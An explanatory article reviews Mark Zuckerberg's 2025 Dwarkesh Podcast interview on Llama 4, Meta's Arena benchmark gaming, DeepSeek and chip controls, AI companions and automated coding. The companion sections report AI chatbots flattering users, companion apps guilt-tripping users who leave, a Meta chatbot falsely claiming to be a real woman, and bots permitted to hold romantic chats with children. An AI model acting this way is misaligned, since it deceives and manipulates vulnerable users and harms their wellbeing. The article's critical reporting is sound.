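# Mark Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025: Llama 4, China and AI companions

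## The interview, Llama 4 and the competition with DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and runs its parent company, Meta, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, which features long interviews, many with people who build or study artificial intelligence. Patel published his first interview with Zuckerberg, *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, on 18 April 2024, the day Meta launched its Llama 3 language models. He published the second, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, on 29 April 2025, about three weeks after the launch of Llama 4.

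In April 2025, Meta's AI assistant had a reach that few companies could match, but the models behind it were in a weaker position. Zuckerberg told Patel that almost a billion people used Meta AI each month, most of them inside WhatsApp. He said that a year earlier, Llama had been the only really innovative model that a company gave away. By the second interview, it had several rivals. The most discussed came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January.

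A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", although the licence may restrict what people do with the model. A reasoning model does extra computation to work through a problem before it answers, and a multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Llama 4 and DeepSeek's main models are also mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. Such a model has two sizes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, and the number active at any moment determines how much computation each word requires.

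### The Llama 4 models

Meta had announced four Llama 4 models and released two, Scout and Maverick, which Zuckerberg described as small to mid-size. Meta sized them for its own products. Each fits on a single server and responds quickly, which matters most for voice. Zuckerberg claimed they offered some of the highest "intelligence per cost" on the market.

Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, had not yet been released. It had more than 2 trillion parameters, and Zuckerberg called it "our first model that's sort of at the frontier". Meta had to build new infrastructure just for its post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable one. He did not expect many people to run Behemoth. Its value was in distillation, which he estimated could preserve 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. Meta also planned to release "Little Llama", a successor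 to the 8-billion-parameter model that had been the most popular of the Llama 3 line, "probably over the next few months". Zuckerberg said a Llama 4 reasoning model would "come out at some point".

Meta's record from the previous year was a good reason to take these promises seriously. In the 2024 interview, Zuckerberg told Patel that a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was still in training and that multimodal versions would follow. Meta delivered both within the year, as Llama 3.1 and 3.2. In 2025, Zuckerberg said, "We basically have a roadmap like that for this year too."

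This time Meta did not release the remaining models on its roadmap. In *Muse Spark* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many makers' models, described Muse Spark as Meta's first new release since Llama 4 in April 2025. Four months later, in *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it named Maverick as Meta's last open-weight release before that August. Together, these statements imply that Meta had not released Behemoth, Little Llama or a Llama 4 reasoning model. Meta did eventually release a reasoning model, Muse Spark, as *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explains. But it came a year after Llama 4, under a new name and from a reorganised laboratory, and Meta kept its weights closed.

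Patel softened his criticism by granting that the full Llama 4 family was not out yet, and Zuckerberg spoke of a "first set" of releases, but Scout and Maverick turned out to be the only Llama 4 models. Maverick has since been surpassed by Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, which scored 35 to Maverick's 14 on the index that Artificial Analysis used in August 2026.

### Chatbot Arena

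Patel criticized Maverick for ranking 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. He added that on a number of major benchmarks it trailed two models in its class, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini and Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zuckerberg answered partly that reasoning models are a different kind of tool. They do best at mathematics and code, but people chatting with an assistant do not want to wait half a minute and are better served by a generally good answer in half a second. He also criticised the benchmarks. He said public tests are skewed towards uses that ordinary people rarely have, and that the product got worse when Meta optimised for them. He also called them "quite easily gameable". Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he thought a great model, was not near the top of the Arena, while his own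 team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank there. He said the released version ranked where it did because it had no such tuning.

Zuckerberg did not mention that Meta had used the tuned version to advertise the release. When it launched Llama 4, the company publicised a second-place Arena score of 1417 from an "experimental" Maverick that it had optimised for conversation and did not offer for download. LMArena, which runs the ranking, then said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and changed its own rules. The ordinary Maverick later ranked in the thirties. By the time Zuckerberg cited the gap between the two versions as a reason to distrust the Arena, Meta had faced public criticism over it for weeks.

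*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), published almost simultaneously with the interview, found that a handful of large companies could test many unpublished variants on the Arena and make only the best performer public. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. This practice inflates scores even without any tuning, because every Arena score includes some random error and the highest of many scores is likely to have benefited from it. If 27 equally good models entered, the top score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. LMArena disputed parts of the study, and real variants do differ in quality, so some of the top variant's advantage would reflect better performance. Still, Zuckerberg was right that companies can game the Arena, and Meta's own conduct was among the best evidence.

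A ranking that favors tuned models might explain why an untuned one like Maverick sits a few places too low, but it explains a fall to 35th much less well, and it has no bearing on the other benchmarks that Patel mentioned. The point about speed applies to o4-mini but not to Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google built that model to be quick and cheap and let developers switch off its extra reasoning. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he praised recent Gemini models for combining reasoning with an ordinary language model.

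Patel then asked which measure Meta did want to win on. "Our benchmark is basically user value in Meta AI," Zuckerberg said. Patel objected that nobody can compare other models that way, and Zuckerberg answered that Meta "might be able to", by running other models itself. Meta could in principle give a random share of its users an assistant that runs on a rival open-weight model and see which group is happier. With a billion users, even a small difference would show up, and the result would be better evidence than most public benchmarks provide. But Zuckerberg mentioned no such experiment, and without one the usage figures are weak evidence of the model's quality, because people use the assistant built into the messaging app they already have. User approval is also open to the problem he had just described, since the experimental Maverick climbed the Arena's rankings by pleasing the users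 who vote there.

Zuckerberg's own experience shows a further problem with judging models by what Meta AI's users currently do. In 2024 he told Patel that Meta had not made coding a priority for Llama 2, because people were not going to ask many coding questions in WhatsApp. The company then found that training on code made its models more rigorous at other things. He also said that if someone else made good advances in reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, "then our product is lame compared to what other people are building". A measure based on current use would have undervalued both abilities. General benchmarks, despite their faults, can detect an ability before a company's own customers know to ask for it.

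Meta soon returned to public comparisons, giving Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Spark for independent testing. The model scored 52, which put Meta behind only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### DeepSeek, chips and electricity

Patel said that DeepSeek had arguably matched Llama despite having less computing power than Meta. He asked Zuckerberg how worried he was that China would win if it was also better at building power stations and data centres.

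Zuckerberg argued that US export controls, which limit the advanced chips companies may sell to China, had left DeepSeek with "partially nerfed chips". To get good results from them, its engineers had to do low-level optimisation that American laboratories could skip. He said this work used up their effort, so DeepSeek's models handled only text when every other major new model was multimodal. By his account, Llama 4 was smaller but "basically in the same ballpark" on text, so it was cheaper for the same intelligence, and it led on images because DeepSeek's models couldn't handle them. He took all this as a sign that the controls were "clearly working in a way".

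DeepSeek's own technical report supports the first part. The company trained DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the American rules of 2022, and its main handicap is that chips communicate with each other more slowly. Much of the engineering in the report addresses this problem. DeepSeek wrote its own communication code, arranged the training so that chips calculate while data is in transit, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to move data. Engineers with unrestricted hardware would have had less reason to do this work.

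Other techniques in the report, such as 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture of experts, would improve efficiency on any chip. Meta adopted both. It trained Behemoth with 8-bit arithmetic, and Patel remarked later in the interview that Llama 4, unlike Llama 3, is a mixture of experts. Zuckerberg's statement that "none of the American labs did it" is therefore true of the workarounds but not of all the techniques in the report.

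The weakest step in Zuckerberg's argument is the one from optimisation to text-only models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 handled only text, but the company had also published separate, smaller models that work with images (DeepSeek-VL2 in December 2024 and Janus-Pro in January 2025), so "it just doesn't exist in their models" went too far. In March 2025, a month before the interview, Alibaba released a small model that takes in text, images, sound and video, despite facing the same chip controls. If the controls were enough to keep a laboratory from working on images, they should have stopped Alibaba too. A simpler reading is that DeepSeek put text and reasoning first. Scarce chips may have reinforced that choice, but Zuckerberg offered no evidence that they forced it.

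The gap was real and lasted more than a year. A Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026), still described the V4 Flash model as text-only, with an experimental multimodal version just released that August. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash with "native visual understanding". If Zuckerberg's remark is read as a forecast that DeepSeek's main line would be slow to add image understanding, it was fairly accurate.

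Zuckerberg was right about size. Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, according to the model listing on Codesota's *Muse Spark* page, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and 37 billion. Maverick therefore needed about 60% of the memory and less than half the computing per word. Whether it matched DeepSeek on text depends on the test. Meta's launch figures put the two within two points on two sets of hard exam questions, with DeepSeek ahead on coding, though Zuckerberg had spent several minutes talking down benchmarks of this kind. The comparison excluded R1 because Meta's reasoning model was not ready. Meta never released that model, so Llama was never compared with DeepSeek's strongest product on equal terms.

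Zuckerberg argued that electricity could undo the American advantage. China "is bringing online more power", he said, and the United States must make it easier to build data centres and produce energy or face "a significant disadvantage". China's official statistics support the premise, showing more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, against about 50 in the United States. Most of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which run well below their rated output, but that does not close an eightfold gap. A country with weaker processors can make up part of the difference by running more of them, which uses more electricity. Cheap power therefore partly offsets export controls, although it cannot replace chips that a country cannot buy or make. Zuckerberg's conclusion also suits Meta's interests as a builder of data centres, so the figures are worth checking, though that is not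 a reason to reject them.

Zuckerberg said the controls were "working in a way" but not what they were supposed to achieve, which is a matter of real disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 is a success for the policy if the aim is to make Chinese laboratories put in effort that American ones can avoid, but a failure if the aim is to keep them from building competitive models. The controls may also have led DeepSeek to develop a lasting skill at economizing on hardware. Its V4.1-Flash model keeps track of a conversation with a quarter of the fast memory its predecessor needed, and DeepSeek used the savings to lower its prices.

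### Where the competition stood in late 2026

In 2025, the US government tightened and then loosened the chip export controls that Zuckerberg described as working. Two weeks before the interview came out, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China even the H20, the weakened chip that had replaced the H800. The government relented that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

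Chinese laboratories went on to lead among open-weight models, and for much of that time Meta had no new one to compete with them. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that in late April 2026, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Xiaomi shared first place among open-weight models with a score of 54. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could download, scored 52, the same score Meta's closed Muse Spark had received three weeks earlier.

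Meta made its serious reply on 15 October 2026, when it announced Muse Spark Open in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model is multimodal, has 816 billion parameters with 42 billion active, and runs on two linked Apple desktop computers. Meta built it for coding and for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself with software tools. Meta claimed that it rivals and in some cases outperforms similar Chinese products, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), but the claim in the title of Meta's announcement covers only American models.

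In Meta's own benchmark table, Muse Spark Open beat the listed competitors on JobBench and on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026). Meta built the model for coding, but it trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 on programming in a terminal and on long software-engineering tasks. It also trailed them on GDPVal-AA, which tests professional work.

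Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, gave much the same ranking in an outside assessment, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). He placed Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which had come out two and three months earlier. He still thought the release was a large step. By his count, without it and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He judged that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had shrunk by roughly half.

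On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) published a harder version of its index, on which Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Among models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek and GLM 5.3 scored highest, with 32. Closed models did better than any of these, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that growth may come from the new tests rather than the models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had since released the model's weights. The model reads images as well as text. According to the listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about as many as Meta had planned for Behemoth.

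In April 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta got about the same results on text as DeepSeek with a smaller model. In October 2026, Lambert rated Meta's Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash about equal, but this time DeepSeek's model was smaller. It had 552 billion parameters, at most 16 billion of them active, while Meta's had 816 billion, with 42 billion active.

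## AI friends, therapists and partners

Zuckerberg expected the most widely used AI to be quick, natural to talk to and present throughout the day. Patel pointed out that some people already had meaningful relationships with AI therapists and AI friends, "maybe more", and asked how to make sure these are healthy. An AI companion is any chatbot, specialised or general-purpose, that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

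### Zuckerberg's case for companions

Zuckerberg replied that companies can't answer many of these questions until they see how people behave. He objected to judging a use harmful in advance because doing so "often cuts off value". He designs products on the principle that people know what is valuable in their lives. When a designer thinks a use is bad but users find it really valuable, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong". He acknowledged that something bad happens in a product "every once in a while" and said that good design should minimise it.

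His main example was people using Meta AI to talk through difficult conversations they needed to have with a girlfriend or a boss. He said many people already did this, and that it would become more compelling as the assistant became more personalized. He also said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more", perhaps 15. He said people feel alone more often than they would like, and suggested that AI could supply some of the missing connection.

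Zuckerberg himself raised the worry that AI would replace human friends and said "my default is that the answer to that is probably not", because in-person connections are better in many ways when people can have them. Many reports left out this answer. Slashdot's *Zuckerberg's Grand Vision*, which drew on several of his appearances, ran under the headline "Most of Your Friends Will Be AI". Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Envisions a Future Where Your Friends Are AI Chatbots* kept the word "probably".

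Zuckerberg expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society finds "the vocabulary" to explain why they are valuable and why the people who use them are rational. He also expected them to become far more lifelike. Companions at the time showed a still image or rough animation, but Meta was developing realistic avatars that would allow "an always-on video chat with the AI".

Zuckerberg described virtual therapists and girlfriends as the work of "a handful of companies". 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* pointed out that Meta was one of them. Meta's AI Studio, where users create chatbot characters, was full of therapists that falsely claimed to hold licences. This is a problem for his argument as well as Meta's reputation, because people can't judge a therapist's value to them if they are misinformed about its qualifications.

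### How many friends Americans have

Zuckerberg named no source for either friendship figure. Quartz and Entrepreneur guessed that he meant a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which 40% of American adults reported three or fewer close friends and 38% reported five or more. That leaves about a fifth with exactly four, so the median was four. Pew asked only about close friends, a narrower group than the "people they would consider friends" that Zuckerberg described.

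The closest match 404 Media could find was a 2024 survey of men for the therapy company Talkspace, which reported averages of five general friends, three close friends and two best friends. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, fits "fewer than three" better. Its respondents in 2004 named an average of about two people they discussed important matters with. But that question counts confidants, including spouses and relatives, and most people also have friends they don't discuss important matters with.

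The figure of 15 resembles a well-known estimate by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar that people typically maintain about 15 close relationships, including those with relatives. If Zuckerberg had this estimate in mind, it undercuts his point, because it describes how many close relationships people already have, not how many they want.

Many people do want more company. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, cites surveys in which about one in four people worldwide feels lonely. But people who want more friends don't necessarily want an AI one, and whether it would help them depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone loses little by talking to an AI, but someone who does it instead of calling a friend may end up with less of the connection that Zuckerberg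 himself thought was better.

### Whether use shows value

Patel called himself "pretty libertarian" about such choices, but he doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spend on it. In a demonstration of Orion, Meta's prototype augmented-reality glasses, he had sat at a breakfast table while Reels, Meta's short videos, scrolled by at the edge of his vision. He imagined an AI girlfriend on the other side, and worried that Meta was removing the friction that keeps people from "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". In AI training, reward hacking means that a model scores well without doing what the score should measure. Patel meant that people could get hooked on whatever gratifies them.

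Zuckerberg answered that "people have a good sense of what they want". He said Meta had built the demonstration to show multitasking and holograms, and he agreed that people would not like things competing for their attention in the corner of their vision. He said that glasses need above all to "get out of the way". He never took up the TikTok example. His answer covers people who dislike a cluttered view, since they will take the glasses off, but not compulsive users, who carry on even when they would rather stop.

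Zuckerberg's reasoning relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do rather than from what they say. This works well when people choose deliberately and can easily change their minds, but less well for social media. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Patel's doubt had some support, although by the same estimate more than two thirds of use has other causes.

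Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with companions. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. They then randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. Over the four weeks, people reported increasing sadness when conversations ended, and it rose faster with the warmer models. People who had talked to the warm versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But warmth had no discernible effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

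Neither people's enjoyment nor their health supports treating the growing demand as a sign of value, as revealed preference would. The experiment doesn't show mass addiction either. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, while 45% came to both want and like it more. The warm versions produced one extra case of wanting more but liking less for every 23 people. That implies roughly a quarter of people with a warm model and a fifth with a cold one showed this pattern, so most cases had little to do with warmth.

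Zuckerberg's example of difficult conversations has a similar weakness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including Meta's, on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were more likely to want to use it again. The experiment measured intentions rather than what people later did, and the critical version shows that a chatbot doesn't have to make matters worse. But a company that judges these conversations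 by user approval would tend to pick the flattering version.

Companies can also influence the behaviour they use to infer what users want. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which tried to manipulate users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. The tactics significantly increased engagement, but the extra minutes were an effect of the manipulation, not evidence that users valued the apps.

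The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader version of this criticism after the interview. He objected that Zuckerberg treats any choice a company can get people to make as good for them, however much the company has distorted their options. Mowshowitz thought that good AI friends and therapists were possible and that Meta could build them, but did not expect it to. In *AI Companion Piece* he argued that companies will by default use personalisation to maximise engagement, as they do on social media. Zuckerberg gave some support for this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, recorded the day before Patel's interview came out, when he listed "growing engagement on the consumer surfaces" as the second of four business opportunities AI offered Meta.

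Justin McLeod, a rival who ran the dating app Hinge, also criticised Zuckerberg. He said that AI friends undermine human connection and compared them to fatty food (Fortune, 2025). McLeod was not a neutral judge, since Hinge makes money by introducing people to each other, but his comparison illustrates the difference between wanting something and benefiting from it.

### Experiments on chatbots and loneliness

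Companions seem to ease loneliness for a short time. In the longest experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about 6 points out of 100 during an average session. But over the week it fell gradually in both groups, and no faster among those with the companion. In a smaller 15-minute experiment, a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did.

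In a longer study, UBC researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive bot called Sam or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, though Sam lifted students' mood more than the journal did.

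Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, though students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggested that people need to give support as well as receive it. If Li is right, the realistic avatars that Zuckerberg described would not solve the problem, because even a lifelike companion does not need its user's support.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, had no significant effect overall on people's social health or relationships. They had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, and people with a stronger wish for connection were more likely to see it that way.

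Two follow-up results support Zuckerberg's trust in users. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In the UBC experiment, students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up their routine, and texting a person was also the activity that helped. But in both experiments researchers assigned people to a chatbot, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

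In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks with different voices and types of conversation, and detected no significant effects of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the study had no group without a chatbot and did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

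Studies that follow people for longer have the same limitation. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots reported feeling more emotionally isolated later, but this was measured with a single survey question. Chatbot use did not predict a significant change on a broader measure of social connection, though people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

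*Living with AI Companions* (2026) most directly addresses whether AI takes the place of people. It surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and some may have turned to the app because their social lives were already shrinking. Even so, the result counts against Zuckerberg's answer of "probably not", which he supported only by citing the advantages of meeting in person.

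The case for AI companions is strongest for people who have nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, said that chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that doctors can diagnose loneliness but "cannot prescribe social connection". *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes an encouraging study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent smart speaker use was associated with less loneliness two months later.

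There is little randomised evidence for this group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Zuckerberg's argument is about these people, but they may have been struggling before they started using companions.

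AI companions can supplement a person's care or replace it. Most participants interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said their AI partners had improved their well-being. One saw a therapist twice a week and used the companion app Kindroid to get through bad moments between sessions. Another stopped taking medication and gave up therapy after a companion helped with stress.

According to Entrepreneur, Zuckerberg predicted that among people without a therapist, "everyone will have an AI" to fill that role. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, than for companions. This evidence supports building therapeutic chatbots, but only weakly supports the improvised therapists in AI Studio.

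### Meta's chatbot rules and teenagers

Three days before Patel published the interview, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's AI companions engaged in sexual talk with minors. 404 Media noted that Meta accused the newspaper of forcing "fringe" scenarios, but minors could no longer use AI Studio by the time the interview came out.

A more damaging report came from Reuters on 14 August 2025, carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). According to the report, an internal Meta document had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to generate false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Zuckerberg had warned Patel against being too prescriptive in advance, but Meta did have detailed rules, and they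 permitted conduct that the company would not defend in public. His principle that people know what is good for them is also weakest when the user is a child.

Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford warned that age limits would not protect vulnerable adults, who could include anyone who is lonely.

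In a letter the day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve and hand over its records (Hawley, 2025). Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in 2023, cited a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions. Later that August, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to regularly remind users they know to be minors that the companion is an AI.

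In January 2026, court filings from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms made internal messages public. Meta employees wrote in the messages that they had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had picked its documents selectively, and that the documents also showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots.

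In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it promised controls that would let parents block private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, although they could still use the Meta AI assistant.

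By September 2026 Meta had also reached a youth safety settlement that Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* called a landmark. Zuckerberg said he wanted YouTube and TikTok to accept the same restrictions, so that tighter rules on Instagram would not send teenagers to those apps. This suits Meta commercially, but it fits poorly with what he told Patel, because if teenagers could be relied on to choose what was good for them, there would be less reason to worry about which app they moved to.

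### From companions to personal agents

Meta's most prominent AI product of September 2026 was an agent rather than a companion. It is called Muse, like the models, and has its own computer in the cloud and works on a user's tasks around the clock. Zuckerberg told Sources that he wanted to give everyone an agent that can "understand their goals" and act for them. He had described a similar vision of highly personal AI in an essay the month before, summarised in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

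People can judge an agent's work more easily than a companion's, because they can check whether the agent did what they asked. So continued use is better evidence of value for an agent than for a companion, at least for tasks whose results the user can see. But an assistant that remembers its user's plans and reads their messages can easily become a confidant too. Zuckerberg used Muse to organise baking projects with his daughter and to critique his martial arts training.

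Muse can connect to people's email and messages, and Zuckerberg said that Meta had designed its cloud computer so that "even Meta cannot see the content". Such privacy would matter just as much for an AI companion. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, across both warm and cold versions of the AI.

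## Automated coding, the pace of AI progress and jobs

Zuckerberg told Patel that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", by which he meant the coding and research agents Meta was building to speed up its work on Llama. Patel based the episode's title on this forecast but extended it to most of Meta's code, as did press reports such as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*.

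Zuckerberg said something close to the wider version at Meta's LlamaCon conference that day. Sherwood News reported that he had no exact figure for how much of the company's code came from AI, but expected AI to do "maybe half the development" within a year.

He told Patel he meant a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team", not autocomplete. Engadget accused him of moving the goalposts, because in January 2025 he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI working as a mid-level engineer that year. But the January forecast was about what AI would be able to do, whereas the April one was about how much of the work it would do, which usually lags behind ability.

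### Whether the coding forecast came true

The 18 months ended in late October 2026, and Meta does not appear to have published the share of its code that AI writes. The closest evidence is a set of internal targets obtained by Business Insider. In the first half of 2026, the organisation behind Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI tools, according to People Matters. If all engineers write equal amounts of code, meeting that target would mean that about half or more of the code was AI-assisted, even if the other 35% of engineers used no AI.

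Meta's AI infrastructure division, whose work is closer to what Zuckerberg was talking about, aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code by February 2026. But a senior manager there wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics", according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*. "AI-assisted" is also a looser standard than the one Zuckerberg set.

Two weeks before the deadline, Meta engineers Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) described an agent much like the one Zuckerberg had in mind. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* explains how a small team built an app for Facebook groups. The agent plans, writes, tests and corrects code in a loop, while an engineer sets the goal, watches and approves the result. They called this "the target we are driving toward, not a finished state", because some stages still needed an engineer in every round.

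Anthropic got there sooner. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent Claude Code, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A securities filing that October put the share at over 90% of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Zuckerberg was therefore right about how fast the technology would move. Given the targets, Meta's model researchers probably passed the halfway mark too, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

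Some of Meta's AI-written code came from its rivals' tools. Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta was trying to wean itself off coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI, and strictly limited how one AI division could use them. Meta also asked thousands of engineers to work with its own agent, MetaCode, to help improve its models, Mann reported in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Zuckerberg had said in 2025 that Meta was "not trying to build a general developer tool", but it launched one, Muse Code, in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026).

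### The intelligence explosion and its physical limits

Patel explained why other laboratories put so much effort into coding. Once AI can do all the work of software engineers and AI researchers, a company could run millions of copies, which might repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. Such a rapid rise in ability, driven by AI improving AI, is called an intelligence explosion. It could end in superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field.

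Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and gave it as the reason for Meta's "big coding effort". He had sounded more doubtful in 2024, when he told Patel that physical constraints made an overnight jump to extreme intelligence unlikely and said, "I don't think the runaway case is a particularly likely one."

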